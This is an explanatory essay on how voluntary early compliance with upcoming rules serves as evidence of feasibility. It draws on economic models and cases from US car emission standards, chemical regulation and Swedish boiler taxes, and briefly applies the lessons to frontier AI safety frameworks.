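# Early compliance windows as evidence about which safety requirements are feasible, from car emissions to frontier AI

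## What an early compliance window is and what it could show

Governments often settle on a requirement, or make clear that one is coming, well before it takes legal effect. An early compliance window is the period when firms can meet the requirement voluntarily, before it binds them. An early adopter is a firm that meets the requirement, or pledges to, before it must.

Regulators usually have to show that a standard is achievable before they impose it, so they watch early adopters. For toxic air pollutants, the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) bases its first standards for an industry directly on the emissions that the industry's cleanest plants already achieve, according to the EPA's *Risk and Technology Review*. Something similar has begun in artificial intelligence. Some frontier AI developers, the companies that train models at or near the current highest level of capability,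 publish frontier safety frameworks, which describe how they assess and limit severe risks from their models. Twelve companies had done so by December 2025, and according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) their frameworks informed binding rules in the EU, California and New York.

Early adopters volunteer, so a standard that suits them may not suit other firms. Whoever writes the rule has to judge how far the early adopters' experience applies to the rest.

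### The usual forms

The loosest form is a pledge, in which firms publicly commit to doing something by a certain date, as car makers did in 2016 with automatic emergency braking. A voluntary code describes good practice and leaves firms to follow it. Codes vary widely in strictness. Harrison's *Challenges in Evaluating Voluntary Environmental Programs* describes the Canadian Responsible Care codes, whose members commit to being aware of all their emissions and to monitoring and controlling them where necessary. The codes do not specify which emissions to monitor or how far to control them, so a firm can follow them fully without showing whether a numerical limit is feasible.

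In a pilot, a regulator and some firms try out a requirement. The Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS), a federal body that advises agencies on procedure, gives an example in *Learning from Regulatory Experience* (2017). An agency considering whether employers should enrol staff in retirement plans by default could ask some large employers to do this for a random selection of their staff and let the rest sign up themselves. Random selection would make the comparison between the two groups sound, but the employers would have volunteered, so other employers might get different results.

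Some opt-ins reward firms for moving early. Under the US Code of Federal Regulations, for example, a plant that cuts its toxic air emissions by 90% (95% for particulates) before the EPA proposes a standard can get six extra years to comply with it.

The last form is the grace period between a law's passage and the date its duties apply. By then firms know the final text, which the signatories of an earlier pledge could only guess at. Experience from this period is therefore closer to actual compliance with the law, but it comes too late to shape the main rule. It can still inform guidance, enforcement and later revisions.

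The form of an early compliance window affects which firms take part. Harrison distinguishes agreements that a government negotiates with particular firms or a whole industry, often under threat of regulation, from open challenges that no particular firm is expected to accept. Negotiated agreements can bring in firms that would ignore an open challenge. Firms also have strategic reasons for joining or staying out.

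### Four questions inside "feasible"

US workplace safety law requires regulators to protect workers "to the extent feasible". According to *OSHA's Feasibility Policy* (2016), a note in the Harvard Law Review, the Supreme Court read "feasible" there as "capable of being done", and lower courts have divided it into technological and economic feasibility. Assessing early evidence requires a slightly finer division into four questions: whether any firm can meet the requirement, whether it can be met at a cost the rule-maker accepts, whether every firm the rule will cover can meet it, and whether an outsider can check compliance. A requirement is feasible if the answer to all four is yes.

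A single plant that meets a limit early, in normal operation, shows that the limit can be met somewhere. Regulators sometimes need even less evidence that a limit is feasible. US courts let the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) rely on technology that no firm uses yet, as long as someone has conceived it and industry could refine and distribute it before the deadline.

An early adopter's accounts are useful evidence of cost, but they become dated because they record what one firm paid its suppliers at one time. Deciding whether that cost is acceptable takes a separate judgment. OSHA, for example, generally presumes that a limit is economically feasible if compliance costs an industry less than 1% of its revenues and less than 10% of its profits, and it looks more closely at industries above those thresholds.

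An early adopter's success is weakest as evidence that every firm can comply. The D.C. Circuit, a US federal appeals court that hears many challenges to agency rules, considered this problem in *National Lime Association v. Environmental Protection Agency* (1980). The EPA had limited the dust that new lime kilns could emit, and argued mainly that the limits were achievable because the plants it tested had met them. The court sent the rule back, chiefly because the agency had not considered whether those plants were representative of the industry. The EPA's own guidelines listed feedstock, operation, size and age as factors to consider. The judges wanted some explanation of how the standard could be met across the range of conditions in which lime plants operate, though they did not require tests at every plant.

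A rule rarely has to be feasible for literally every firm. OSHA treats a limit as technologically feasible if firms can meet it in most operations most of the time, and the courts accept rules that would ruin some marginal firms. Even so, the workplaces that find compliance hardest can change the limit, as they did in OSHA's rule on hexavalent chromium, a carcinogenic form of the metal. OSHA proposed a limit of 1 microgram per cubic metre of air but settled on 5, because ventilation and changes in working methods could not achieve 1 in a substantial number of industries and operations. For painting aircraft, it required such controls to reach only 25, with respirators making up the difference. An agency that had looked only at workplaces already close to 1 would have missed these difficulties.

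Many programs make no provision for outsiders to check compliance. Harrison cites a European Commission study of 137 voluntary agreements, of which 118 did not require firms to report their monitoring results and 47 required no monitoring at all. The voluntary commitments on frontier AI have the same weakness. According to *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026), the laboratories choose their own definition of safety, judge their own compliance with it and decide what the results mean. A company may well be doing everything it promised under such an arrangement, but its experience cannot show that a regulator would be able to confirm it.

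### Promises, reported actions and measured results

Early evidence also differs in what supports it. A promise shows that a firm believes it can meet the requirement, or wants to appear confident that it can. A reported action is the firm's own account of what it did. A measured result comes from a test, instrument or record that someone can compare with that account.

What companies report can differ widely from what is measured. Under a 1992 law, the US Department of Energy created a registry where companies could report cuts in greenhouse gases. Kim and Lyon's *Strategic environmental disclosure* (2011) compared what electric utilities reported with what they emitted. As a group, the participants reported reductions while their emissions rose. An earlier version of the study used fuel-use data that utilities had to file with another federal agency, and found that 323 of 550 reports coincided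 with actual increases in emissions. The University of Michigan's *Power companies turn on the greenwash* (2007) explains that companies could do this without lying, because they could report on individual projects instead of the whole company and choose their own baseline, even a hypothetical one. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) compares AI companies' promises with their conduct.

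A program may not have caused the improvement measured under it. The part that would not have happened without the program is called additionality. Canada's ARET program began in 1994 and invited firms to cut toxic discharges, letting each plant pick its own base year from 1988 onwards. By the end of 1998 discharges had fallen 67% from those base years, but Harrison notes that roughly half of the reduction came before the program started. Carbon offsets have a similar problem. The Clean Development Mechanism let firms in rich countries meet part of their emission targets by paying for projects in poorer ones. Calel, Colmer and colleagues (2025), in *Do carbon offsets offset carbon?*, studied over 1,000 Indian wind farms and estimated that at least 52% of the approved offsets went to projects that would very likely have gone ahead anyway.

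Low additionality is a serious fault in a program that claims credit for the improvement. It matters less for judging feasibility, because a plant that would have cut its emissions anyway still shows that the method works. But both that evidence and the reported cost then come from a plant whose operator already wanted to make the change.

### Ten firms

A small example shows how early cost data can mislead. Suppose a rule will cover ten firms whose compliance costs, once they have had practice, are 1, 2, 3 and so on up to 10. A firm complying for the first time pays 50% more, and firms join early if their first-time cost is at most 4.5. The three firms with the lowest costs would pay 1.5, 3 and 4.5, so they join. The other seven would each pay at least 6, so they stay out. The regulator therefore finds a mean cost of 3 in the early data.

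| | Mean first-time cost | Mean eventual cost |
|---|---|---|
| The three firms that join | 3 | 2 |
| All ten firms | 8.25 | 5.5 |

The three early adopters report a mean cost of 3, but the regulator needs the mean for all ten firms after learning, which is 5.5. Self-selection bias, the error of treating firms that chose to take part as typical of all firms, lowers the estimate by 3.5, from 5.5 to 2. The learning effect is the fall in the cost of meeting a requirement as firms and suppliers gain experience. It has not happened yet when the three firms report, which raises the estimate by 1, from 2 to 3, a little over half the true mean. The mean also hides how much costs vary between firms. A regulator prepared to accept a cost of 5 per firm would see no early adopter above 4.5, yet half of the ten firms would pay more than 5 even after learning.

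With other numbers, the estimate would be too high instead of too low. If first-time costs were double the eventual ones and firms joined at any cost up to 12, six firms would join and report a mean cost of 7.

The size of the learning effect depends on the technology. Researchers often model it as y = ax^(−b), where y is unit cost, x is the total amount built so far, and a and b are constants. Each doubling of x then multiplies the cost by 2^(−b). Rubin, Taylor and colleagues (2004), in *Learning curves for environmental technology and their importance for climate policy analysis*, fitted this curve to two pollution controls at coal-fired power plants. Capital costs fell by 11% per doubling of installed capacity for scrubbers, which remove sulphur dioxide, and by 12% for a catalytic system that removes nitrogen oxides. At 11% per doubling, eliminating a first-time premium of 50% takes about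 three and a half doublings, or roughly eleven times the original capacity. Three volunteers in ten are unlikely to build that much. Scrubbers spread country by country as governments adopted rules strict enough to require or encourage them, so much of the learning came after the rules.

Redesign can cut costs faster. The AI developer Anthropic reports in *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* that the first version of its filter against dangerous requests raised computing costs by 23.7%, while the next version added about 1%. The newer filter also refused only 0.05% of harmless queries, 87% fewer than its predecessor. A rule-maker relying on the first cost figure would have overestimated the cost of the later safeguard more than twentyfold. But these are one company's figures for its own models, and a smaller developer might pay more.

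Volunteers can also differ from other firms in ways unrelated to the cost of compliance. *Paying to pollute* (Chen, Ryan and Xu, VoxDev, 2025) examines Chinese manufacturers that sold carbon offsets. These firms had forecast a 20% fall in emissions, but their emissions rose 49% in four years. The economists' model attributes 70% of the rise to selection, since the firms that applied and won approval tended to be growing fast, and so the volunteers looked worse than the typical firm.

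### Firms that stay out

The seven firms that did not join are harder to interpret, because the regulator sees only that they stayed out. A firm may be unable to comply, unwilling, or waiting. In the example, the fourth firm is waiting. Its eventual cost of 4 is below the limit of 4.5, and only the first-time premium puts it off. The six firms with higher costs are unwilling to comply even at their eventual cost. None of the seven is unable to comply, but the list of participants would be the same if all of them were.

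Firms sometimes turn down feasible projects that would pay off. In *Information programs for technology adoption*, the economists Soren Anderson and Richard Newell studied manufacturing plants that had received government-sponsored energy audits. The plants adopted about half of the recommended projects, and their choices implied that they wanted a return of 50 to 100% before investing. Waiting can also be sensible, because regulators sometimes extend deadlines. In a steel-mill case published by FindLaw, the D.C. Circuit upheld the EPA's decision to give mills more time to meet emission standards. A mill that had hurried to comply would have spent its money sooner than it had to.

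Asking the firms does not always help. In the lime case, the EPA invited the industry to submit data supporting one of its main objections, and the industry did not respond. The judges wondered whether the data would have been unfavourable to the industry, but they still sent the rule back. A firm outside a program may even be outperforming those inside, as with the utilities Kim and Lyon studied, where non-participants' emissions fell.

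### What to ask of each case

Any early compliance window therefore raises five questions. What did the program ask firms to do voluntarily? Which firms joined, and which stayed out? What did the early data show, and were they promises, reports or measurements? What did the binding rule then require, and had the volunteers tried the same thing? Once every firm had to comply, was the requirement easier or harder to meet than the early data had suggested?

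## Why some firms comply early and what their choice signals

In the ten-firm example, firms joined whenever complying was cheap enough. Real firms have other reasons too, and a firm's reason affects what a regulator can learn from its choice. Economists have concentrated on four reasons. Early compliance may cost little or even save money. Customers or investors may reward it. It may convince politicians that a rule is unnecessary. Or it may lead to a rule that hurts competitors more than it hurts the early adopter.

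### Savings and customers

Pollution is sometimes a sign of waste, and then reducing it pays for itself. In *Green Firms Bearing Gifts* (Regulation, 2003), the economist Thomas Lyon describes how the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, worked with Dow Chemical to find inexpensive ways to cut toxic emissions at a plant in Michigan. Emissions fell by 37% and the company saved $5.6 million a year. The group then invited 65 other firms to try similar projects, and none accepted. A regulator who looked only at Dow would have concluded that such cuts save money. The refusals do not disprove this, but they left only one plant's figures to support it.

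Lyon thinks savings and demand for "green" products explain only a modest share of voluntary action. Denicolò points out in *A signaling model of environmental overcompliance* (2008) that customer demand is a poor explanation when a firm cleans up a production process or an ingredient it sells to other manufacturers, because customers can't reward a change they don't notice. Where customers do pay extra, the early adopter's profits can mislead a regulator, because much of the premium may vanish once every competitor must meet the same standard.

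### Heading off a rule

Voluntary improvements can weaken a campaign for regulation. *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett, 1998) models this effect, known as preemption. Firms first choose how much pollution to cut voluntarily. Consumers see the result and decide whether to organise and lobby for a stricter rule. If they do, the firms lobby too, and the political process determines the rule. Because organising takes consumers time and money, firms can sometimes cut pollution just enough that consumers no longer find it worthwhile to campaign for further cuts.

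Preempting consumers' lobbying works only if their cost of organising falls in a middle range. If it is very high, consumers would not lobby anyway, so firms have nothing to preempt. If it is very low, satisfying consumers in advance may cost firms more than it is worth. When firms do preempt lobbying, the model implies that both sides do better than they would have after a political fight, provided that neither side's lobbying has much effect on how well the other's works.

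Maxwell and colleagues tested the theory on releases of 17 toxic chemicals in US states between 1987 and 1992. Total releases fell by 40% although no regulation required it. The economists used the number of conservation-group members per head as a measure of the threat of regulation. States with more members per head had lower releases, even after the economists allowed for the possibility that pollution drives people to join. The result fits preemption, but active local groups could also influence firms in other ways, such as through bad publicity.

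The chemical industry created its Responsible Care program after a leak at Union Carbide's plant in Bhopal killed thousands of people and a survey found that Americans trusted chemical companies about as little as they trusted tobacco companies. Lyon, in Regulation, counts forestalling government intervention among the program's main aims. *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?* reports experiments in which even fairly modest voluntary programs made voters, activists and government officials less inclined to seek strict regulation. The effect was strongest when every company in an industry took part.

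An industry-wide voluntary program meant to avoid regulation has less self-selection bias than a program with a few volunteers. But its members have reason to do only enough to avoid it, so their experience shows that a modest requirement is feasible and provides little evidence about a strict one.

### Inviting a rule

A firm can gain from a rule that raises its own costs if the rule raises its competitors' costs more. Economists call this raising rivals' costs. The best-known example involves chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the refrigerants and propellants that damage the ozone layer. DuPont developed them in the 1930s, but by the 1970s its patents had long expired and CFCs had become a low-margin commodity. In 1987 the Montreal Protocol called for a 50% cut in production by 1999. The following year DuPont volunteered to stop making CFCs by 1999, and in 1990 governments agreed to end production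 by 2000.

According to Puller's *The strategic use of innovation to influence regulatory standards* (2006), DuPont spent more than $400 million developing substitutes, and smaller producers were far behind. The head of the UN Environment Programme said that the negotiations had been about "who was going to gain an edge over who". Lyon argues in *Regulation* that DuPont's action showed regulators that a phase-out would cost less than they had thought. It is hard to say how much difference this made, because strong new evidence of damage to the ozone layer had appeared shortly before DuPont's announcement. Lyon also thinks the environmental benefits probably outweighed any loss of competition, so DuPont's interest in the rule was not a reason to reject it.

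Other firms have asked regulators to act against products they invented. In 2002 the chemical company Syngenta sued the EPA for failing to ban a pesticide on which Syngenta had once held the patent. *For Safety or Profit?* (Perlman, 2019) examined two decades of US pesticide rules and companies' petitions to change them. It found that rules had routinely become stricter for older, less profitable products, and that companies had lobbied for stricter standards on their own less profitable products. Banning a product that anyone can copy makes room for a patented, more expensive replacement. The safety evidence a company volunteers may be accurate, but the company has a commercial reason for choosing when to volunteer it and about which product.

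The evidence about the appliance maker Whirlpool is thinner. Whirlpool invested heavily in efficient refrigerators and then lobbied for stronger efficiency rules. Puller quotes a vice-president of Maytag, a competitor and so not a neutral source, who said Whirlpool believed that "government regulations can be used to their competitive advantage". Still, when the Department of Energy set refrigerator standards in 1998, it worried that requiring all manufacturers to match the leading firm's efficiency might raise antitrust concerns.

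A firm's lobbying helps show why it improved early. A firm trying to head off a rule would prefer that the rule never came, while a firm trying to burden its rivals may campaign for it. A firm that improves shortly before a rule takes effect may have neither motive and may simply expect the rule and want to be ready.

### Early adoption as a signal

Denicolò models when a government should treat early adoption as evidence that a rule would be affordable. Two firms sell the same product. Each can make it with a dirty technology that harms third parties or a clean one that costs more but does no such harm. Going clean adds θ to firm 1's cost per unit and θ + c to firm 2's, so c is firm 1's cost advantage. Both firms know whether θ is low or high, but the government does not.

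The government wants the best overall result for consumers, firms and third parties. A rule requiring the clean technology is worth having only if θ is low. The government initially thinks θ is low with probability χ, which is too small to justify a rule. In the first of two periods, firm 1 decides whether to adopt the clean technology without a rule, while firm 2 stays with the dirty one. The government sees firm 1's choice, revises that probability and decides whether to impose the rule in the second period.

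An announcement from firm 1 that θ is low is not convincing. Firm 1's advantage is large enough that it would gain from the rule, and so make the same announcement, whether θ is low or high. Adopting early is more convincing because it costs firm 1 some first-period profit, and costs more if θ is high. Firm 2 has no convincing message, because it would call the clean technology expensive whether or not that was true.

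Suppose firm 1 always adopts early if θ is low, and adopts with probability x if θ is high. By Bayes' rule, a government that sees it adopt should put the probability that θ is low at

χ / (χ + (1 − χ)x)

Suppose the probability that compliance costs (θ) are low is χ = 0.3, and the government regulates only if it puts that probability above 0.5 after seeing firm 1's choice. Out of 100 such industries, costs are low in 30, and firm 1 adopts early in all of them. If firm 1 also adopts early in a fraction x = 0.2 of the other 70, that adds 14 early adopters. Costs are then low for 30 of the 44 early adopters, or 68%, so the government regulates.

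| Chance x that a high-cost firm adopts early | Low-cost early adopters | High-cost early adopters | Probability that costs are low |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 0.2 | 30 | 14 | 0.68 |
| 0.43 | 30 | 30 | 0.50 |
| 0.6 | 30 | 42 | 0.42 |
| 1 | 30 | 70 | 0.30 |

Once the share of high-cost firms that adopt early, x, exceeds 3/7 (about 0.43), early adoption no longer persuades the government. If every high-cost firm adopts early, the government learns nothing from adoption and its probability estimate stays at 0.3.

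The value of x depends on how much firm 1 cares about its profits after the rule. In one of Denicolò's numerical examples, the highest price any buyer will pay is 1, θ is either 0 or 0.125, and c is 0.25. When both firms use the dirty technology, each earns 0.111. If firm 1 has high costs (θ = 0.125) and goes clean alone, it earns 0.063, or 0.049 less. If the government then imposes the rule, firm 1 earns 0.141, or 0.030 more than when both firms were dirty, and firm 2's profit falls to 0.016. Bluffing is therefore profitable for a high-cost firm 1 only if the second period counts about 1.65 times as much as the first, perhaps because the rule will last for many years.

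Below that point only low-cost firms adopt early, so the government can infer low costs from early adoption. Above it, a high-cost firm would bluff by adopting early if that guaranteed regulation. But if every high-cost firm bluffed, the government would stop regulating in response. In the outcome Denicolò considers most reasonable, high-cost firms bluff just often enough to leave the government undecided (x = 0.43 in the table), and the government regulates just often enough for a bluff to break even. If the second period counts 3.3 times as much as the first, the government regulates half the time.

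Denicolò calls the result "over-overcompliance", because firms comply early even where a stricter rule is not worth having. In the 100 industries, 30 high-cost firms adopt early, and 15 of them get a rule that does more harm than good. Another 15 industries, all low-cost, go without a rule that would have been worthwhile. The gains from the good rules exactly offset the losses from the bad ones, so the government does no better in the second period than if it had ignored early adopters. It makes these mistakes even though it weighs everyone's interests evenly, the condition under which Lyon had suggested in *Regulation* that signalling benefits society.

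Denicolò calls the theory's conditions restrictive and does not offer it as a replacement for the others. It does imply that a rebuilt factory is better evidence of low costs than a trial the firm can abandon, because early adoption costs more and bluffing is profitable less often when firm 1 cannot switch back to the dirty technology.

### When the cost advantage is unknown

In Denicolò's model, the government knows c, the difference between the two firms' costs. A real regulator often does not know this difference, and early adoption reveals at most the early adopter's own cost.

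The cost gap between the firms can decide whether a rule is worthwhile. Suppose, in the same example, that the clean technology costs firm 1 nothing and that each dirty unit does 0.08 of harm. Denicolò's formulas imply that the rule does more good than harm if firm 2's cost is 0.1, but more harm than good if it is 0.25, because prices rise and firm 2 produces much less. Firm 1 adopts early in both cases, so the government can't tell from its choice which case it faces.

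Firms with the largest cost advantage over their competitors are the most likely to adopt early. Suppose firm 1 can adopt the clean technology at a cost of 0.125. If firm 2 would pay 0.15 more, early adoption is profitable for firm 1 only if the second period counts more than eight times as much as the first. If firm 2 would pay 0.4 more, early adoption is profitable when the second period counts 0.7 times as much. A regulator who sees a firm volunteer should therefore raise its estimate of what competitors would have to pay. The volunteers in the ten-firm example had low costs, but here firms volunteer partly because other firms' costs are high.

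In the 1990s, the industry association opposed California's rules for cleaner gasoline, but Arco, the largest firm, supported them and asked the California Air Resources Board to base its standard on a gasoline Arco had already developed. Denicolò cites this as a likely case of signalling and notes a study that found the industry was more concentrated afterwards.

In June 1991 another refiner, Unocal, showed the board internal research suggesting that refiners could reduce emissions fairly cheaply by changing certain properties of gasoline. The board adopted its standard that November. According to Puller, Unocal did not mention its patent application, which overlapped with the standard, and did not announce that it would collect royalties until January 1995, about a year and a half before the standard took effect. Courts later awarded it 5.75 cents a gallon from refiners that infringed the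 patent. The early figures may have been a fair account of the cost of making the fuel, but they left out what competitors would have to pay Unocal.

### Holding back

Other firms may hold back good performance if they expect the regulator to respond with a stricter standard. Some analysts have blamed this ratchet effect for delays to US car emission standards in the 1970s.

Puller combined the ratchet effect and raising rivals' costs in one model. A regulator announces a standard, and firms decide how much to invest in cheaper ways of meeting it. The regulator sees the results and revises the standard, and then the firms compete for customers. Unlike the government in Denicolò's model, this regulator has full information about costs, but it cannot promise to leave the standard alone.

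Investing in research lowers a firm's compliance costs. It also leads the regulator to tighten the standard, which raises rivals' costs. But the firm must pay for the research, the tighter standard raises its own costs too, and competitors may copy what it learns. Puller solved the model numerically for a monopoly and for two identical competitors.

| | Pollution per unit that the standard removes | Level of innovation | Share of the possible gain in welfare |
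|---|---|---|---|
| Monopoly, regulator keeps its promise | 90% | 0.12 | 98% |
| Monopoly, regulator can revise | 77% | 0 | 83% |
| Two firms, regulator keeps its promise | 98% | 0.10 | 100% |
| Two firms, regulator can revise | 97% | 0.08 | 99% |

A monopolist facing a regulator who can revise the standard does no research and gets a weaker standard as a result. With two firms, neither can safely hold back, because the other could innovate and prompt the regulator to set a standard that hurts the firm that held back. This incentive depends on firms keeping their discoveries from each other. When at least 80% of each firm's innovation leaks to the other, both stop innovating and the standard falls to 90%.

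The outcome also depends on how much the firms' compliance costs differ. If firm 2's costs are only slightly higher than firm 1's, firm 1 has little reason to do more, because the regulator eases the standard to keep the market competitive. If the gap is larger, firm 1 innovates heavily and the regulator sets a standard so high that firm 2 leaves the market. If the gap is larger still, the regulator gives up on regulating. Puller did not test these results against data and warns that they depend on the model's particular equations.

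The model suggests that before relying on early results, a regulator should check whether one firm dominates the industry or whether firms do all their research jointly. In either case, the industry may be able to do better than its early performance indicates. In 1989 the big carmakers and oil refiners set up a joint research project on cleaner gasoline, but Unocal and Arco also did their own research. Puller argues that independent research of this kind discourages an industry from agreeing to hold back. If a leading firm has strong patents, its early results are more likely to be real but harder for competitors to match.

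### Swedish boilers

In *The informational value of environmental taxes*, Ambec and Coria (2021) studied what regulators do when firms reveal their costs. Sweden has taxed nitrogen oxide emissions from large boilers since 1992 and returns the revenue to the taxed plants in proportion to the energy they produce. Local authorities also set emission limits for individual boilers and revise them from time to time.

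The tax can reveal a firm's costs because it gives the firm a reason to cut emissions below its limit. A firm saves money by cutting until the next unit costs as much to cut as the tax on it. If cutting is cheap, the firm ends up well below its limit, and the authority can work out roughly what its costs are. But a firm that expects the authority to use this information may stop at the limit and pay the extra tax. In Ambec and Coria's model, firms with the lowest costs still reveal them, because hiding them would cost too much in tax. Firms with somewhat higher costs stop at the limit, and the authority cannot tell them apart from firms that would struggle to do better.

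The data cover 516 taxed boilers and 223 untaxed ones between 1980 and 2012. Authorities had revised 60% of the limits for taxed boilers and 41% of those for untaxed boilers. Taxed boilers are generally larger, but they were still roughly 20 to 30% more likely to face a revision after the economists adjusted for size, industry and other differences. Among the taxed boilers, those furthest below their limits were also more likely to face a revision.

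The evidence that revisions were stricter is weaker. The first revision for a taxed boiler was about 40% stricter on average than the first for an untaxed one, but the difference disappeared when Ambec and Coria included later revisions, possibly because authorities learned from the taxed boilers and then set stricter limits for the untaxed ones. Among taxed boilers that were already running when the tax began, those emitting well below their limits had revisions about 24% stricter, but there was no clear effect among taxed boilers as a whole.

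These results support one part of the ratchet effect, since regulators did revisit the limits of firms that performed well. They do not show that any firm held back. The Swedish authorities had emission measurements only for taxed boilers, and a firm that stops at its limit to hide low costs reports the same emissions as one that can do no better. Authorities also may not always have punished good performance. Boilers with equipment for reducing nitrogen oxides had their limits revised more often, but the revisions seem to have been milder for those running when the tax began. Ambec and Coria suggest that authorities may have wanted to reward the investment, though the statistical evidence for this is weak.

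## US car emission standards, 1970 to 1975

At the end of 1970 Congress required cars of the 1975 model year, which would go on sale in late summer 1974, to emit at least 90% less carbon monoxide and hydrocarbons (mostly unburned fuel) than 1970 models. Nitrogen oxides had to fall 90% from their 1971 level by the 1976 model year. *Linking Induced Technological Change, Competitiveness and Environmental Regulation* (Lee, Veloso and Hounshell, 2007) gives the resulting limits as 0.41 grams of hydrocarbons, 3.4 of carbon monoxide and 0.4 of nitrogen oxides per mile.

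A technology-forcing standard like this one sets a level that firms cannot reach with the technology they have, so they must develop something better. Carmakers could use any method to meet it. Earlier federal laws had tied car standards to existing technology, and progress had been slow. In 1969 the Justice Department had sued the four largest carmakers for conspiring to delay emission controls, so Congress had reason to doubt the industry's claims about feasibility.

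No program asked firms to comply early, but any carmaker could build a car that met the limits before 1975. Unusually for a grace period, early results could change the deadline, because the law let carmakers apply for a one-year suspension. *The Making of the Clean Air Act* (Daniels 2020) reports that some senators were willing to allow a second year, but Edmund Muskie, the bill's main sponsor, refused. To grant the suspension, the head of the EPA had to find that it was essential to the public interest, that the companies had tried in good faith, that they had shown the technology was not available, and that a National Academy of Sciences study did not indicate otherwise.

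### Predictions from three cars

Volvo applied for a suspension in March 1972, and International Harvester, Ford, Chrysler and General Motors (GM) soon followed. Their best hope of meeting the limits was the catalytic converter, a device in the exhaust that uses metals such as platinum to burn off leftover hydrocarbons and carbon monoxide. The companies said it was not ready.

The raw data supported the carmakers' case for a delay. According to the D.C. Circuit's *International Harvester Co. v. Ruckelshaus* (1973), the EPA had results from 500 test vehicles, and only one had met the limits. None had met them after 50,000 miles, the distance over which a car had to comply. But many of these cars carried old or experimental equipment, and carmakers seeking a delay had little reason to produce good results, an incentive similar to the ratchet effect. William Ruckelshaus, the EPA's first administrator,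 therefore tried to predict how well the best equipment would perform by 1975.

The EPA's basic formula was

emissions at 50,000 miles = emissions at 4,000 miles × deterioration factor

Its staff raised the figures to account for lead in petrol, which coats a catalyst and stops it working, and for differences between prototypes and production cars. They also lowered the figures because they assumed that owners would replace the catalyst once, although the companies had not tested replacements.

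Whether a car met the hydrocarbon limit of 0.41 grams per mile could depend on its deterioration factor, the number by which its emissions at 4,000 miles were multiplied to estimate its emissions at 50,000 miles. One Chrysler emitted 0.27 grams per mile at 4,000 miles. The EPA's factor for that car was 0.67, which implies that it would get cleaner with age and emit about 0.18 grams per mile at 50,000 miles. With the factor of 2.5 that the National Academy had used in its own work, the same car would emit about 0.68 grams per mile and fail. The EPA reached its factor of 0.67 only after dropping some readings that it blamed on faults outside the catalyst.

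GM had mostly tested a different type of catalyst, so the EPA used emissions from GM cars without catalysts to calculate what they would be with a catalyst that had worked mainly on Fords. Its prediction for the three biggest carmakers was based on one Ford, one Chrysler and one hypothetical GM car. In May 1972 Ruckelshaus refused to suspend the standards, saying the companies had not shown that the technology was unavailable.

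### The cost of being wrong

The four American applicants appealed, and the D.C. Circuit ruled in February 1973. It rejected GM's argument that "available" meant already in existence when a company applied. The court held that the EPA could predict progress during the roughly two years that carmakers needed to prepare for production. But the agency had to show that its prediction method was reliable, and the judges had "grave doubts" about that.

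How reliable the method had to be depended on how much harm a mistake would cause. An EPA official had argued at the hearings that wrongly refusing a delay was the safer mistake, because the agency could relax the limits later if nobody could meet them, but could do little about a delay that turned out to be unnecessary.

The judges disagreed. If the EPA wrongly refused a delay, it could in theory shut down an industry on which about one American job in seven depended. They thought it far more likely that the EPA would relax the limits late, but that would punish the company that had done most to comply. They believed Ford was ahead of GM, so Ford might fit costly equipment that made its cars drive worse, and the EPA might then relax the limits to suit a competitor that had not.

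Wrongly granting a delay seemed less harmful than wrongly refusing one. The National Academy estimated that one more year would have a small effect on total emissions, because 1974 models already had to cut hydrocarbons by 80% and carbon monoxide by 69% compared with uncontrolled cars. Refusing a delay might even increase pollution, if drivers disliked the new cars and kept their old ones.

The court put no numbers on these harms, but its reasoning can be written as a simple formula. Let p be the probability that the industry can meet the limits on time, L the harm from wrongly refusing a delay and G the harm from wrongly granting one. Refusing then costs (1 − p)L on average and granting costs pG, so refusing is better only if

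p > L / (L + G)

If wrongly refusing to delay the standards does as much harm as wrongly delaying them, the EPA can refuse when it is just over 50% sure that carmakers can comply. If a wrong refusal is nine times as harmful, the EPA needs to be more than 90% sure. A prediction from three cars could not give it that much confidence.

The court told the EPA to look at the evidence again within 60 days, but did not order a delay. It suggested interim limits as a compromise. It also agreed with the agency that carmakers did not have to keep every model on sale, provided they could meet basic demand for new cars. Chief Judge Bazelon agreed with the result but thought judges lacked the knowledge to assess deterioration factors. He would have required the EPA to let the companies challenge its method before it decided.

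### The evidence a year later

The evidence was much better by the second hearings, in March 1973. Ruckelshaus's second decision (Senate Committee on Public Works, *Decision of the Administrator of the Environmental Protection Agency Regarding Suspension*, 1973) describes six GM cars that had completed 50,000 miles. Three met the limits at the end and two almost did. The National Academy had found in January 1972 that the technology was not available. In February 1973 it concluded that cars with catalysts would pass the official tests, but doubted they would stay within the limits in everyday use.

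This time the EPA showed the companies its method in advance and examined each engine family separately. It simulated the official tests about 250,000 times to account for variation between cars, and counted only results in which it had 95% confidence.

| | Share of sales almost certain to pass the 1975 limits |
|---|---|
| GM | 93% |
| Ford | 55% |
| American Motors | 26% |
| International Harvester | 26% |
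| Chrysler | 0% |
| Whole industry | at least 66% |

GM, which the court had thought was behind Ford, now had by far the best result. Chrysler's zero is harder to interpret, because the company had also tried less. It spent between a sixth and a tenth as much on emission control as Ford or GM, and about a third as much per dollar of sales. In September 1972 it rejected a catalyst supplier whose product it had tested on nine cars and chose one whose product it had never tested on a car. Ruckelshaus found that price, which differed by about $5 a car, was a dominant influence. He had serious reservations about Chrysler's good faith but accepted it, because refusing Chrysler alone might have closed the company in 1975.

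The companies also argued that catalysts would fail on the road, and Chrysler reported failure rates of up to 40%. The EPA found that many of these reported failures were physical damage that hardly affected performance. One badly melted Chrysler catalyst still removed 70% of the hydrocarbons and 90% of the carbon monoxide.

The carmakers' warning about production was stronger. No one had mass-produced these catalysts, and the industry would need more than ten million in the first year. Ruckelshaus said he might have discounted this warning had it come only from carmakers, who wanted a delay. But two suppliers of catalysts or catalyst parts said much the same, although a delay would cost them sales.

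In April 1973 the EPA administrator suspended the 1975 standards for one year and set interim limits. California's limits were strict enough to require catalysts on all new cars sold there, about a tenth of national sales. Most models sold elsewhere could meet the limits without catalysts.

| Grams per mile | Hydrocarbons | Carbon monoxide | Nitrogen oxides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncontrolled cars | 8.7 | 87 | 3.5 |
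| 1974 limit | 3.0 | 28 | 3.1 |
| 1975 interim limit, most states | 1.5 | 15 | 3.1 |
| 1975 interim limit, California | 0.9 | 9 | 2.0 |
| Original 1975 limit | 0.41 | 3.4 | 3.1 |

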